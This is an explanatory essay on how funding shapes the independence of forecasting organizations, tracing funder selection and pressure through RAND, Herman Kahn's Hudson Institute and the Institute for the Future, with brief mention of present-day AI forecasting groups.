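# Who pays for forecasts: funding and independence from the postwar futures institutes to AI forecasters

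## What does independence mean for an organization that forecasts?

Forecasting organizations estimate such things as when a technology will arrive, how fast a population will grow, or how likely a war is. The work takes years of salaries, which readers seldom pay for. Governments, companies and foundations do, and many of them care how the forecast comes out. People who call a forecaster "independent" usually mean that the funders' interests do not matter, but they may mean this in different ways. Some mean that no funder changed a finding, others that no funder decided which questions the forecaster took up (agenda influence), and others only that an outsider has no good reason to distrust the forecaster. An institute can be independent in one of these senses but not another, and people often confuse them when they argue about particular cases.

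### From RAND to AI forecasting

Modern futures research grew out of military planning. The British and American militaries used mathematics to plan operations in the Second World War, and after 1945, as Seefried recounts in *Steering the future* (2013), American think tanks continued to use such methods during the Cold War. The US Army Air Forces created the best known, RAND, in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company; it became an independent nonprofit in 1948, according to RAND's *Our History*. Two of RAND's techniques spread far beyond the military. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires, and after each round the experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. A scenario describes how events might lead, step by step, from the present to one possible future; practitioners usually trace the technique to Herman Kahn,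 a nuclear strategist at RAND. By the late 1960s RAND researchers and the sociologist Daniel Bell had founded the Institute for the Future as a "civilian RAND", in Andersson's phrase from *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012).

Today's AI forecasting groups do related work on a single technology. Some specialize in trend measurement, which means regularly measuring AI capability, computing power or cost as a basis for forecasts. Epoch AI, for example, estimates how much computing power developers use to train their models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Other groups survey experts, run forecasting tournaments or write scenarios. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a company's models or review its claims about risk. Much of this work involves access dependence,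 meaning that researchers cannot study the products without models, data or staff time from the companies.

### Ways of paying

| Form of payment | What the payer provides | Who usually sets the question |
|---|---|---|
| Contract research | A fee for work that a client commissions | The client |
| Multi-client study | Subscriptions from many companies or agencies to one study | The organization, with an eye to what will sell |
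| General support | A grant the recipient may spend on any of its work | The organization |
| Earmarked grant | A grant tied to a named project | Funder and recipient, by negotiation |
| Public appropriation | Money that a legislature votes, often year by year | Whoever the founding law names |
| Gift in kind | Goods or services in place of cash, such as free computing | The organization, within the limits of the gift |

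A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) argued that a think tank's autonomy depends more on how it is funded than on who funds it, because short project grants leave little time for its own research. On Think Tanks' *Undue influence* describes how large government funds limit this autonomy. Officials choose the theme a few years before any think tank can apply, and applicants then fit their interests to it.

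A grant without conditions can also create dependence if it is large enough. An institute that gets nine tenths of its income from one general-support grant is free to choose its work, but it would lose most of its income if the funder didn't renew the grant. Funding concentration, the share of income that comes from the largest source, therefore matters separately from the form of funding. By the Quincy Institute speaker's figures, most think tanks worldwide rely on a single donor for 30 percent or less of their funding, while a fifth rely on one for 80 percent or more. RAND needed a second backer when it left Douglas. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, the Ford Foundation made it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave it $1 million in operating capital, and in 1952 Ford enlarged its loan so that RAND could diversify its research.

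### How a payer can matter

Imagine an institute of twelve people that forecasts how soon robots will replace warehouse workers. A large retailer pays most of its bills.

The retailer can influence the report by choosing the question. It can ask how much money robots will save by 2035 but not how many people will lose their jobs, and every number in the report may still be right. Evidence from British government contracts suggests that this kind of influence is important. In *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group surveyed just over 200 academics who had done commissioned research for government, most of it evaluating policies. Reports supported the policy 23 percent of the time when the researchers had set the questions, compared with 50 percent when officials had. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since departments may specify studies most closely when the programs already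 work.

A funder can also choose which forecasters to support. The retailer gives a grant to an economist who has argued for years that robots will arrive soon. She continues to make the same argument, but the grant now pays for three assistants to work with her.

Most people picture a bought report as one the funder has edited or withheld. The retailer might ask the institute to move an awkward table to an appendix, or hold the report back until after its annual meeting. In the LSE survey, officials had asked about half of the researchers for at least one substantial change to their findings, and most of those researchers compromised. One described a department that demanded an extra analysis four days before the deadline, disliked the result, and pressed by phone and email until the figures came out of the executive summary. Yet the LSE GV314 Group found no clear sign that requests for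 changes produced more favorable reports overall. Its evidence is self-reported, and researchers may be reluctant to admit that they gave way.

A funder can threaten not to renew a grant just by remarking over lunch that next year's budget looks tight. Outsiders find it hard to tell why a grant was not renewed. In the early 1960s the Ford Foundation paid the French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel for Futuribles, a series of essays on the future of democratic institutions. He soon grew more interested in the theory of conjecture, and people at the foundation complained that he had strayed. The grant expired in 1967 and Ford did not renew it. That looks like punishment for straying, but Andersson also records another historian's suggestion that American interest in France had waned after de Gaulle's break with NATO in 1966. Clients also leave because they are dissatisfied. A Berlin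 futures center lost government money for a simulation model between 1972 and 1974. On a related project, Seefried found, officials complained that they could not understand the center's texts and that its staff lacked administrative experience.

A company can put pressure on a forecasting organization without paying it, by controlling its access to information. For example, a retailer might let an institute's staff count robots on its warehouse floors, then stop the visits after a gloomy report, saying they are no longer convenient. This pressure would not appear in the institute's accounts.

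Self-censorship is even harder to detect. The institute's director cuts a paragraph on injuries before anyone at the retailer has seen it. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas looked at 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks, all of which acknowledged money from nuclear arms contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Their interviewees rarely reported outright censorship, but most of the analysts admitted censoring themselves. A grant manager at a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems told them the company hoped recipients would think twice before saying anything harmful to it. But Egeland and Pelopidas gave the most weight to funders' power to decide who gets to write at all. They have their own position in this argument, since Pelopidas directs a research program that refuses money from both the nuclear weapons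 industry and antinuclear activists.

### Why forecasts are more exposed than other research

All of these channels exist in medicine and economics too, but another laboratory can repeat an experiment, and a racing tipster learns the result the same afternoon. A forecast about the year 2050 cannot be checked in either way while it still matters. In 1964 RAND's Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon published a Delphi study whose subjects included nuclear war, mining on the moon and computers as the most significant form of intelligence. With no outcomes to score, they had to rely on agreement among the experts instead of measured accuracy, which gave whoever picked the panel a good deal of influence over the result. The procedure also encouraged agreement: in the version that Helmer described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), the organizers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the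 middle half to defend or reconsider it.

Even after the forecast date arrives, a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 20 percent chance, another gave it 5 percent, and it did not happen. The first had put 80 percent on that result and the second 95 percent, so a reader who began undecided between them should now favor the second by only 54 to 46. It takes many resolved forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart. A forecast can also change the outcome if governments act on it.

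Readers judge forecasts by their source. In 1969 the peace researcher Johan Galtung and the journalist Robert Jungk complained that governments, militaries or large corporations had ordered and financed at least four fifths of all work on the future, and they warned of a monopoly over it. They objected to who paid, whether or not any particular forecast was wrong. De Jouvenel's book *The Art of Conjecture* grew out of his years of Ford Foundation funding, yet it became something like a bible for the critics of American forecasting. Former members of the critics' federation told Andersson that they had not known of his American connections.

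### Funder selection and funder pressure

If an institute reports what its funder wanted to hear, the funder may have pressed for that finding, or the institute may have guessed what would please. The funder may instead have sought out people who already believed it. In that case, called funder selection, the findings suit the funder although nobody had to change them. The finding may also be true. As the LSE GV314 Group pointed out, counting every favorable report as a surrender requires assuming that every policy is bad.

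Donors can bias a field by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes their views for money, as Holman and Bruner show in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Transparify's *Think Tank Funding* (2014) cites the commentator Jim Lakely for the view that apparent conflicts of interest may not matter much, because donors can simply support think tanks that share their opinions. That argument defends only the integrity of individual researchers.

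In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to find out. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and researchers like him, who published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their measure became the standard one. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him, and they had paid him because he held them.

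Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of twenty researchers who care only about the truth. They must choose between no treatment, which succeeds with probability 0.50, and a drug, which succeeds with probability 0.45. Because methods differ, researcher *i* sees the drug succeed at a personal rate *pᵢ*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.45. A company funds *i* only if *pᵢ* is more than 0.03 above that mean. The funding adds *F* trials per round to the 50 to 100 that a researcher starts with. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, with a probability equal to that researcher's share of all trials. With *F* = 100, a researcher who would have run 75 trials runs 175, which makes them more than twice as likely to be copied by the next newcomer. Even modest funding made the community markedly less likely to settle on the better option,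 and more funding made it worse. When everyone started with the same method, the company could not favor one method over another, and its money had no such effect. Adding an independent public funder did not automatically help, because when it backed the most productive researchers, many of them were productive because of the company's money.

The simulation shows that selection can mislead an honest field, but not how often it does. It could happen in forecasting, because forecasters disagree about which trend to extend and which experts to ask, and they have no equivalent of the 1989 trial to settle the disagreement.

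### Three tests

To separate selection from pressure, one needs evidence on which they predict different things.

A published result that is unwelcome to the funder, known as a finding against interest, is evidence against pressure from that funder. How strong the evidence is depends on what the funder wanted. A government may welcome a harsh report on its predecessor's policy, and a company may accept a small embarrassment for the credibility it brings. Such findings also reveal little about selection. Several industry-funded cardiologists helped lead the trial that exposed the dangers of the heart drugs, which is to their credit, but the trial came too late to help patients treated in the preceding decade.

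A change of funder makes it easier to tell pressure or anticipation from selection, because it shows whether the view or the funding came first. Pressure or anticipation is more likely if the forecasts shift soon after the funding does, and selection is more likely if the view predates the grant and outlasts it. Morganroth's case fits selection. So does that of his colleague Robert Winkle, who began with industry money but lost his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and started testing the companies' drugs more rigorously. Forecasters are harder to judge this way because their staff, their methods and the world often change in the same year as the funder.

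The right to publish is the easiest of the three to check, since a contract or grant letter normally settles it. If the client could veto or delay reports, even an unaltered favorable report is weaker evidence, because an unfavorable one might never have appeared. If the institute held the right, a funder could still apply informal pressure. The LSE Impact Blog (2017) quotes the head of a think tank who told all donors that they could not control results, but who wanted to see a difficult colleague's statement before it was published. The statement was posted before that review and then removed. The head denied ever censoring anything and cited questions about "accuracy or tone". A grant agreement would show whether a donor could have blocked the statement, but not whether the head had donors in mind when asking to see it.

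## Did Hudson Institute's clients pay for its optimism?

Herman Kahn left RAND in 1961 and that July founded the Hudson Institute in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with Max Singer, a young government lawyer who had been his colleague at RAND, and Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York attorney. Kahn was already notorious for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which argued that a nuclear war might well happen and that a country could survive one. By the mid-1970s he was also known for arguing that the world economy could keep growing for another century or two, and about a hundred companies were paying for his forecasts. Companies like growth, so they may have been paying for good news. Whether they were depends on what Kahn thought before they became clients and whether he told them things they didn't want to hear.

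### Living on civil defense

In November 1961, four months after Hudson's founding, the Office of Civil Defense, the Pentagon agency in charge of fallout shelters, gave it a contract worth $503,286. By January 1966 the agency had awarded Hudson seven more contracts, bringing the total to $1.72 million. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that all of Hudson's contracts through fiscal year 1966 came to $5.74 million. Of that, 30 percent came from civil defense and 60 percent from other government agencies, including the Air Force and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The remaining 10 percent came from outside government.

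Several of the civil defense awards went to Hudson because the agency wanted Kahn himself. The agency's job was to prepare the country for nuclear attack, and Kahn was the best-known proponent of the view that people could survive one. This is a clear case of funder selection. The agency was still unhappy with much of Hudson's work.

In March 1968, the auditors published a review of three of the contracts, worth about $600,000 in total. Congress had become curious about the Pentagon's heavy use of "think factories", and Hudson was a large supplier. Hudson had delivered eleven study reports under the three contracts, and the government paid $45,000 to $52,000 for each year of a researcher's time. Civil defense officials considered seven of the reports either less useful than expected or in need of major revision. One official called a report on low-budget shelter systems "a rehash of old,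 if not tired, ideas" and complained that it argued only one side. Another said that a paper on rating blast shelters contained nothing new and that its author did not know the subject well enough. A third thought a report on crisis management was superficial but approved it, partly because the agency had already paid for it.

The auditors collected officials' opinions of the research rather than judging it themselves, and directed most of their own criticism at the agency. Its contracts described the work in a few general sentences. One task was to assess the emerging world situation, predict the main trends of the next decade and work out what they meant for civil defense. The agency's rules required three formal conferences during each contract, but the auditors found no record of any. On one contract, Hudson sent its first progress report after seven months, when two thirds of the planned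 research was already done. The agency's monitor asked what the studies had to do with the contract. A senior official criticized Hudson for doing them but decided they could be rationalized as falling within the contract's terms, and the agency accepted them.

Although this was contract research, the client had very little influence over what Hudson studied. Hudson wrote broad proposals, the agency kept the contracts just as broad, and Kahn's staff studied what interested them. In the British survey of commissioned researchers, officials who set the questions tended to get reports that supported their policies. The civil defense officials set hardly any of Hudson's questions and didn't much like the reports they got.

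The agency did control publication, so readers saw only the civil defense work it allowed Hudson to publish. It refused to publish the blast-shelter paper as a final report and kept three others from general circulation. Hudson submitted a draft on low-cost fallout shelters in March 1965, and the agency approved it that July, subject to minor changes. A new division director then reopened the matter, and for a time the agency forbade anyone to quote the paper. It gave final approval in March 1967. Officials said their objections were about quality, and nothing in the audit suggests that they were hiding awkward conclusions.

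Kahn replied in a letter of October 1967 that he agreed with many of the auditors' suggestions for ordinary research, but that Hudson did something different. He said it speculated about major policy issues and accepted only contracts that left it free to develop its thinking as it went along. He wrote that such work should be judged by its "batting average", and that too high an average would suggest the researchers were not being adventurous enough. He added that people in charge of a government program often react badly to outsiders who comment on it. The acting director of civil defense also defended Hudson. He said that the auditors had discussed seven of about 25 reports Hudson had delivered under all eight contracts, and that the basic purpose of hiring such an institute was to stimulate thought.

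The batting-average argument is reasonable up to a point, since a speculative institute that never fails is probably not speculating. But Kahn did not say what average would be too low, and without that threshold a client cannot tell bold research from poor research. His remark about touchy officials fits the evidence less well. Most of the complaints were that the reports were stale or shallow, which is not usually what officials complain about when their programs are under attack.

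### From the Pentagon to the boardroom

Kahn and his colleagues at Hudson Institute were looking for wider subjects, and for other people to pay for them, well before the institute's military funding ran down. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), which draws on hundreds of boxes of Hudson's papers, dates its first corporate venture, the Futures Program, to May 1964. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency was then renewing a contract with Hudson every year, and continued to do so until 1972. According to the institute's own *History & Values*, however, the staff began to examine domestic, social and economic issues as funding for military research decreased. A company paid between $5,000 and $25,000 to join the Futures Program, which entitled it to reports, newsletters and seminars. Clients in the first year included IBM, Lockheed and Corning Glass International.

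In the 1970s, as more think tanks competed for government grants, Hudson ran into funding problems and turned increasingly to corporations such as IBM and Mobil. It still did federal work, such as *Domestic and World Trends (1980-2000) Affecting the Future of Aviation* (Friedman, Overholt and colleagues, 1975), written for a NASA study of the outlook for aeronautics. Its main corporate product was a multi-client study that it launched in December 1969 and turned into the Corporate Environment Program the next year. A hundred corporations financed it, including General Electric, Mitsubishi, Royal Dutch/Shell, Time, Volvo and Xerox.

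The clients paid for essays, research memoranda, books of charts, and seminars in the United States, Europe and Japan. The seminars were performances in which Kahn talked for hours, sometimes days, between two screens, with hundreds of slides and many jokes. The conversation continued on hikes and over long dinners with plenty of alcohol. A three-hour briefing for the directors of the construction company Bechtel covered changing values, technological crises that might slow growth, the rise of Japanese business and the organization of multinational companies.

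Fosbrook gives no price for the 1970 program. If the 1964 fees still applied, a hundred subscribers would have brought in between $500,000 and $2.5 million. The average subscriber supplied about one percent of the program's money, which matters more for independence than the total. Mobil or Volvo could cancel without doing much harm, so no single company had much leverage. Having many subscribers would not have protected the institute if most of them disliked a conclusion.

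Many subscribers wanted help with uncertainty. By the late 1960s corporate planners had lost confidence in forecasts that extrapolated from recent sales and national income. Energy companies had relied on such forecasts when they invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power, and the chemical industry ended up with far too much capacity. Two of Shell's planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, first came across scenario planning at Hudson's seminars, and Shell later developed its own version. Subscribers also liked Hudson's optimism. In Fosbrook's account, Kahn offered them a way to think about technological and social change that differed from the warnings of the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

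Futurism also had political value. Benke's *Domestic in Every Place, Foreign in None* describes how business lobbies in the early 1970s fought the Burke-Hartke bill, which would have put new taxes on multinational corporations. The lobbyists borrowed an idea from futurists, who had been presenting such corporations as ideal institutions for securing world peace. A hopeful picture of the corporate future could therefore be worth money to a company whether or not the company used it for planning. Benke's subject is corporate futurism in general, however, so this does not show that Hudson's subscribers joined for that reason.

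### Who paid for which forecast

| Work | Who paid | Main expectation |
|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* (1967) | The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, through a commission | Growth and rising living standards, with variations in which things go worse |
| *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) | Hudson's own history names no sponsor | Japan becomes an economic giant |
| Corporate Environment Program memoranda (1974) | About 100 companies | Falling oil prices and continued world growth |
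| *The Next 200 Years* (1976) | No sponsor established, but Kahn had set out much of the argument for the corporate program | Innovation overcomes scarcity, and living standards rise |

*The Year 2000* made Kahn's name in business, but no business commissioned it. In 1965 the American Academy invited him to join its Commission on the Year 2000, chaired by Daniel Bell, and the commission then paid Hudson for a set of scenarios. Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener put the book together in a hurry, reusing pages almost word for word from a report Kahn had written in 1963 for the Advanced Research Projects Agency. The Pentagon had therefore already paid for much of the method that the Academy paid Hudson to apply to peacetime.

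Kahn and Wiener extended thirteen long-running trends thirty-three years ahead to produce their "Standard World", in which technology ends most scarcity and the remaining misery comes mainly from the anxieties of wealth. They also described "Canonical Variations", in which the world becomes more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. They warned that thirty-three years without political or technological surprises would be very surprising.

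Kahn's opinion of Japan also came before the corporate program. In 1962 he was already predicting that Japan would become the world's second-largest economy, eight years before he published the book and before Mitsubishi's money arrived. He did develop close ties with Japanese politicians and company heads, who probably welcomed the forecast.

*The Next 200 Years* has the closest link to corporate money. Two years before the book appeared, Kahn sent subscribers a chart comparing two views of growth. He called one "neo-Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who had argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. It held that the world has a fixed stock of resources, each further unit costs more to extract, and exponential growth must end in collapse. The other view, plainly his own, was that people learn how to produce more by producing. He thought existing technology, or something close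 to it, could support 20 or 30 billion people for centuries at $20,000 to $30,000 a head in 1974 dollars.

Kahn and Martel (1974), in *Hudson Standard World #1*, gave the subscribers a fuller reply to the pessimists. They agreed that exponential growth would stop, but for different reasons. Economic development leads to smaller families, they argued, so population growth would peak between 1975 and 1985 and the total would eventually level off at between 10 and 30 billion. They expected world output to grow by up to 6 percent a year for another decade and then more slowly for a century or two, because people had become rich and safe, not because they had run out of food or metals. World output grew more slowly over the next decade than it had in the postwar boom. Martel went on to write *The Next 200 Years* with Kahn and William Brown. No company had to commission the book, because a hundred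 companies had already helped pay to develop its argument.

### Was Kahn an optimist already?

Kahn was an optimist before Hudson's corporate clients found him, even about nuclear war, a grimmer subject than economic growth. *On Thermonuclear War* dates from his years at RAND, which was funded largely by the Air Force. The 1963 report for the Pentagon included one family of future worlds labeled "Mostly Peaceful and Prosperous" and another labeled "Many Structural Stresses". The Standard World was on Hudson's seminar charts by 1966, when nine tenths of the institute's contract money still came from government.

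Kahn's work after the clients found him is harder to defend. Fosbrook compared the scenarios that Hudson wrote for the corporate program with those in *The Year 2000* and found that the later ones came closer to predicting steady growth and prosperity. They had lost some of the earlier sense that technology might do harm. The timing is consistent with clients pressing for optimism or Hudson anticipating what they wanted, but *The Limits to Growth* may also explain the change. It came out in 1972, in the middle of the period, and gave Kahn a pessimistic view to argue against. People who argue against pessimists usually become more emphatic in their optimism, regardless of who pays them.

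In Fosbrook's account of the program, no subscriber asks Kahn to alter a forecast. Subscribers also heard about less optimistic possibilities. Kahn and Martel presented their Standard World as the first of ten global projections, said that some colleagues at Hudson disagreed with it, and allowed for a depression or a long recession. They expected a number of poorer countries to acquire nuclear weapons. On the whole, this looks like funder selection, perhaps with some shift toward what the customers wanted to hear. The evidence for that shift is one historian's reading of the scenarios, which cannot separate the companies' influence from the effect of the quarrel with the Club of Rome.

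### What he told them about oil

At a meeting in Aspen in September 1972, Kahn showed members of the program a price curve that he said both the big oil companies and government officials believed in. It showed Persian Gulf oil soon reaching about $3 a barrel and then rising steadily for ten or fifteen years. Kahn said he could find no such pattern in the history of prices. He thought a boom followed by a bust was more likely, and he drew the bust at about 1982, just when the companies' ten-year programs to develop new energy sources would start to produce.

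The October War came a year later, and oil prices roughly quadrupled. In *Oil Prices and Energy in General*, Kahn (1974) told the subscribers that the high price would not last, because most cartels fail and the oil exporters disagreed about nearly everything. By his account, the big oil companies were planning on $9 to $13 a barrel in the early 1980s, while he and some of his colleagues expected $3 to $7. He advised readers not to take agreement between businessmen and officials as proof that they were right, since both groups sometimes followed the same fashion.

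This forecast was unwelcome to Shell because it implied that the company might be spending heavily on projects that cheap oil would ruin. Volvo, however, had every reason to welcome cheaper gasoline. In a multi-client study, almost any price forecast will disappoint some subscribers and please others, so the oil forecast shows that Kahn was willing to contradict individual clients but is little evidence of whether he would have contradicted all of them. The oil companies were closer to the truth for the rest of the decade. Prices jumped again after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and the collapse that Kahn had predicted did not come until 1986.

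Some of his other advice was easier for subscribers to accept. He told them that inflation led the government to overtax them, because depreciation allowances based on old prices no longer covered the cost of new machines. He suggested that Washington keep the domestic price of oil from falling below about $6 a barrel to protect coal companies and railroads, and he asked members for ideas on how the government might encourage coal production.

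The same memoranda show that Kahn wanted his forecasts to influence events. He hoped that many of his ideas about energy would prove self-fulfilling, and under a table of future American oil production he listed his sources as government agencies, private estimates, "the imagination of Herman Kahn, and a self-fulfilling prophecy." In a memorandum on inflation, he listed reasons the world would probably avoid a financial panic, including that more people were coming to accept Hudson's view of oil prices. Even if that view was wrong, he wrote, their acceptance of it would make the next year or so easier to deal with.

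He meant this partly as a joke about forecasting and partly as economics, since expectations move markets. He objected to *The Limits to Growth* on related grounds. He thought that its computer model left out the potential for innovation, and that people who lost their optimism might also lose their aspirations. If a forecaster thinks a hopeful forecast does good even when it is false, readers should discount his hopeful forecasts somewhat, whether his money comes from Mobil, the Pentagon or nobody. That belief seems a better reason for caution about Kahn than his client list.

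### The questions that went unasked

Kahn's sharpest critics objected more to what he measured than to his numbers. The social philosopher William Irwin Thompson argued in *At the Edge of History* that Kahn's projections favored the growth of corporations and machines at the expense of individuals, society and the environment. Elsewhere he said that Kahn and Hudson were teaching the world's future leaders that more enterprise was the only measure of progress. Willis Harman, an engineer who led research on the future at the Stanford Research Institute, thought Kahn started from the wrong question when he asked how technology could solve the problems that growth produced. Harman wanted to know whether the values that had built modern technology were fit to govern its use.

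Some of what Kahn and Martel wrote supports the critics. They argued that cutting the number of cars would reduce air pollution by a factor of two or three at most, whereas a redesigned or substitute engine might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100. That may well be good engineering, but it is also the comparison a car manufacturer would choose, and it leaves aside whether cities would be better with fewer cars. Kahn also listed badly timed environmental and safety rules among four American mistakes behind the energy crisis, though he thought this one forgivable.

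A table in the 1974 material quantifies Thompson's complaint. Kahn projected that between 1975 and 2000 output per head in the rich countries would rise from $3,300 to $8,600 in 1973 dollars. In the poorest group it would rise from $110 to $180, while that group's population grew from 0.9 billion to 1.7 billion. The ratio of rich to poor output per head would therefore rise from 30 to nearly 48. In the table's title, Kahn called this a "slightly optimistic scenario". He showed the gap openly, but a forecaster working for an aid agency would probably have begun with it.

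Harman's career suggests that money had something to do with this, though not how much. He began his research on the future in 1967 at a center that the federal government funded to study education policy, and from 1972 he had support from the Kettering Foundation. Neither funder was a car or oil company, and he asked about values. But he had arrived with strong spiritual convictions and would very likely have asked about them anyway. Kahn had wanted some of the same education money. The government turned Hudson down for one of its two education policy centers, but the one at Syracuse University later hired Kahn as a contractor.

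Kahn's defenders say that critics mistook one scenario for the whole of his work. He and Wiener had offered the Standard World to provoke discussion, always alongside variations, and Kahn and Martel repeated in 1974 that it was not a prediction. In *Herman Kahn*, a sympathetic portrait, the Hudson author Aligica quotes him as opposing both "sloppy, emotional thinking" and "fashionable thinking". Fosbrook finds Thompson's description broadly true of the Standard World but considers the neglected alternatives more interesting. That view is fair to the books, but Kahn built the variations by changing political and economic conditions around the same trends, and a world in which people decided they had enough was not prominent among them.

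### After Kahn

Kahn died suddenly in July 1983. The next year Hudson moved from Croton to Indianapolis, after the city and the Lilly Endowment, a foundation built on a pharmaceutical fortune, recruited it.

*The New York Times* had called Hudson a "one-man think tank" as early as 1968, and the institute relied on Kahn to bring in money. The Office of Civil Defense had awarded several contracts in order to get him, and executives paid to hear him talk. His secretaries turned transcripts of the talks into material for his books. The Office of Civil Defense had issued eight contracts in just over four years, each of which reimbursed Hudson's costs and added a fixed fee. Such contracts keep researchers employed but build up hardly any reserve.

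With a hundred companies in its corporate program, Hudson was protected against the loss of any one client, but not against the loss of Herman Kahn, whom they had all come to hear. In Indianapolis the institute recruited a broader research staff. The forecast it now counts as a landmark of those years, *Workforce 2000* (1987), covered American workers over the next thirteen years, whereas Kahn had forecast the world economy over the next two hundred.

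## Why did the Institute for the Future turn from grants to contracts?

Hudson depended on contracts from its first months. The Institute for the Future, also an offshoot of RAND, began with a grant from the Ford Foundation and a plan to study public problems. By the mid-1980s it was forecasting the cough syrup market for an advertising agency. Start-up grants run out, which probably explains much of the change. But the institute was already selling forecasts to companies about a year after it opened, and at least one founder saw early on that forecasts could make money.

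### A civilian use for RAND's methods

In May 1965 Olaf Helmer, who had helped invent the Delphi method, sent RAND's research council a memo on the corporation's future. He wanted to apply RAND's tested techniques to cities, education, pollution and arms control. *The Future of the World* (Andersson 2018) places the memo among several in which Helmer presented research on the future as a way to revive RAND's spirit of social innovation. Andersson's earlier article notes that in 1967 he claimed this new science would let people handle social and political problems as confidently as problems in physics and chemistry.

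His partners in the new institute included Theodore Gordon, a Douglas Aircraft engineer who had run the 1964 Delphi study with him, and Paul Baran, a RAND engineer who had worked out how to send messages across a network in small blocks, as the internet now does. Andersson dates the institute to 1966, the year of its first brochure, while the institute counts from 1968. The founders planned to look between five and fifty years ahead. Wesleyan University's *Institute for the Future records* lists their planned subjects, including housing, welfare, public health, education, food, energy and public order. In the articles of incorporation, which the institute still quotes, they wrote that society needed the means to deal with such questions "before they become tomorrow's critical problems."

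The institute evidently expected to grow. Around 1968, Kamnitzer and Marks's *Institute for the Future Physical Development Plan* laid out an "Eastern Headquarters" in Middletown, Connecticut, home of Wesleyan University, with which the institute had close ties.

### Ford's money and its limits

The Ford Foundation made the founding grant, and Andersson also names the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, as an early funder. SourceWatch's *Institute for the Future* quotes the institute as also claiming "active interest and support" from RAND, the Russell Sage Foundation, the Eugene and Agnes Meyer Foundation and the Conference Board, a research association of large companies, which need not mean that all of them gave money. The institute's short histories name Ford but omit the size, length and conditions of its grant. Without those details, nobody can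 work out the institute's funding concentration in its first years or exactly when the grant ran out.

Foundation money suited the founders' aims. The Ford Foundation had no weapons to buy or products to sell, and it could pay for a study that no government department had a budget for, such as one on what Americans would value in the year 2000. The researchers could then publish the result, whereas much of RAND's work for the Air Force had been secret.

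A start-up grant provides this freedom only for a while. It pays for an office and the first salaries, and the foundation usually expects the recipient to find other income before the money runs out. A large contract can take a year to negotiate and staff must be paid every month, so an institute with no endowment has to look for customers while it still has a grant. If it waits until the last check arrives, it has to take whatever work it can get.

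Some critics would have objected to Ford's money too. Andersson lists the foundation and RAND among the bodies that dominated the forecasting boom of the early 1960s and tied it to American security policy. The institute's board also included Henry David of the National Science Foundation. Having a funder's official on the board is a conflict of interest, in that a reasonable outsider might worry about it, although nothing suggests that David influenced a finding.

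### Clients from the first year

Helmer and Gordon were selling Delphi to companies in the same years they were setting up the institute. They turned it into a board game for Kaiser Aluminum, which gave it to its managers for Christmas. Players raised or lowered the odds of events such as a major strike at home or a revolution in a country that supplied aluminum. In Andersson's account, Gordon realized that "he could make a buck on this," and he went on to set up several consultancies based on Delphi. Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* says the researchers who left RAND did so because they believed their methods could serve society as a whole. Gordon may well have had both motives.

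The institute's first numbered research reports, listed in Wesleyan University's *Box 3*, date from April 1969 and concern employee benefits. Its studies of Connecticut came five months later. The Online Archive of California's *Institute for the Future*, a catalogue of the institute's reports at Stanford, lists the payer for many of them. The payers include the glass-fiber maker Owens-Corning in August 1969 and the telephone company AT&T, for a two-volume study, in January 1970. The table gives a sample of what followed.

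| Date | Payer | Subject | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1970 | Russell Sage Foundation | A regular official report on the nation's future | Not in the title |
| April 1971 | Chase Manhattan | Relations between business and society | Next five years |
| September 1971 | AT&T | The telephone industry | 1970–1985 |
| March 1974 | National Science Foundation | Effects of no-fault car insurance | Not in the title |
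| June 1975 | Remington Arms | Hunting and gun ownership | Not in the title |
| October 1975 | Monsanto | A "conservation-minded world" | To 1990 |
| April 1977 | Chemical Bank | Banking in the United States | Next five years |
| September 1985 | Jordan, Case, Taylor & McGrath, an advertising agency | The market for cough syrup | 1985–1995 |
| October 1985 | Pacific Power & Light | The company's future market | 1985–2005 |

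Foundations and government agencies continued to pay for the institute's work, but often as clients. The institute had started on a foundation's grant, and by June 1970 it was selling foundations advice on how to make grants. That month Helmer and Helen Helmer wrote a study for the Kettering Foundation of new ventures it might support, and published a general report on what foundations should fund next.

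### The defense agency's network

The Institute for the Future's *Forecasting the Internet* describes one of the institute's first projects, a 1971 project that Baran brought with him. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was also funding Hudson, paid for it. By this account, the money was for building a prototype of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, but that can't be quite right, since the Arpanet had been running since 1969. The institute's reports to ARPA between 1972 and 1974 are titled "Policy-Formulation Interrogation Network", and they led to FORUM, a system that let experts in different places confer by computer.

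Helmer had planned a similar system before ARPA paid for one. His proposal for the institute included a network of linked computers that could immediately run a Delphi study on any question, for business leaders or members of Congress. The founders had left RAND to find civilian uses for military methods, but within a few years a military agency was funding their work. The institute published what it learned in five volumes, *Group Communication through Computers*, and the National Science Foundation supported related work. By the 1980s the institute was advising companies such as American Express and Procter & Gamble on holding meetings by computer, telephone and video. Its research into a forecasting method had grown into a consulting business, much of which had little to do with forecasting.

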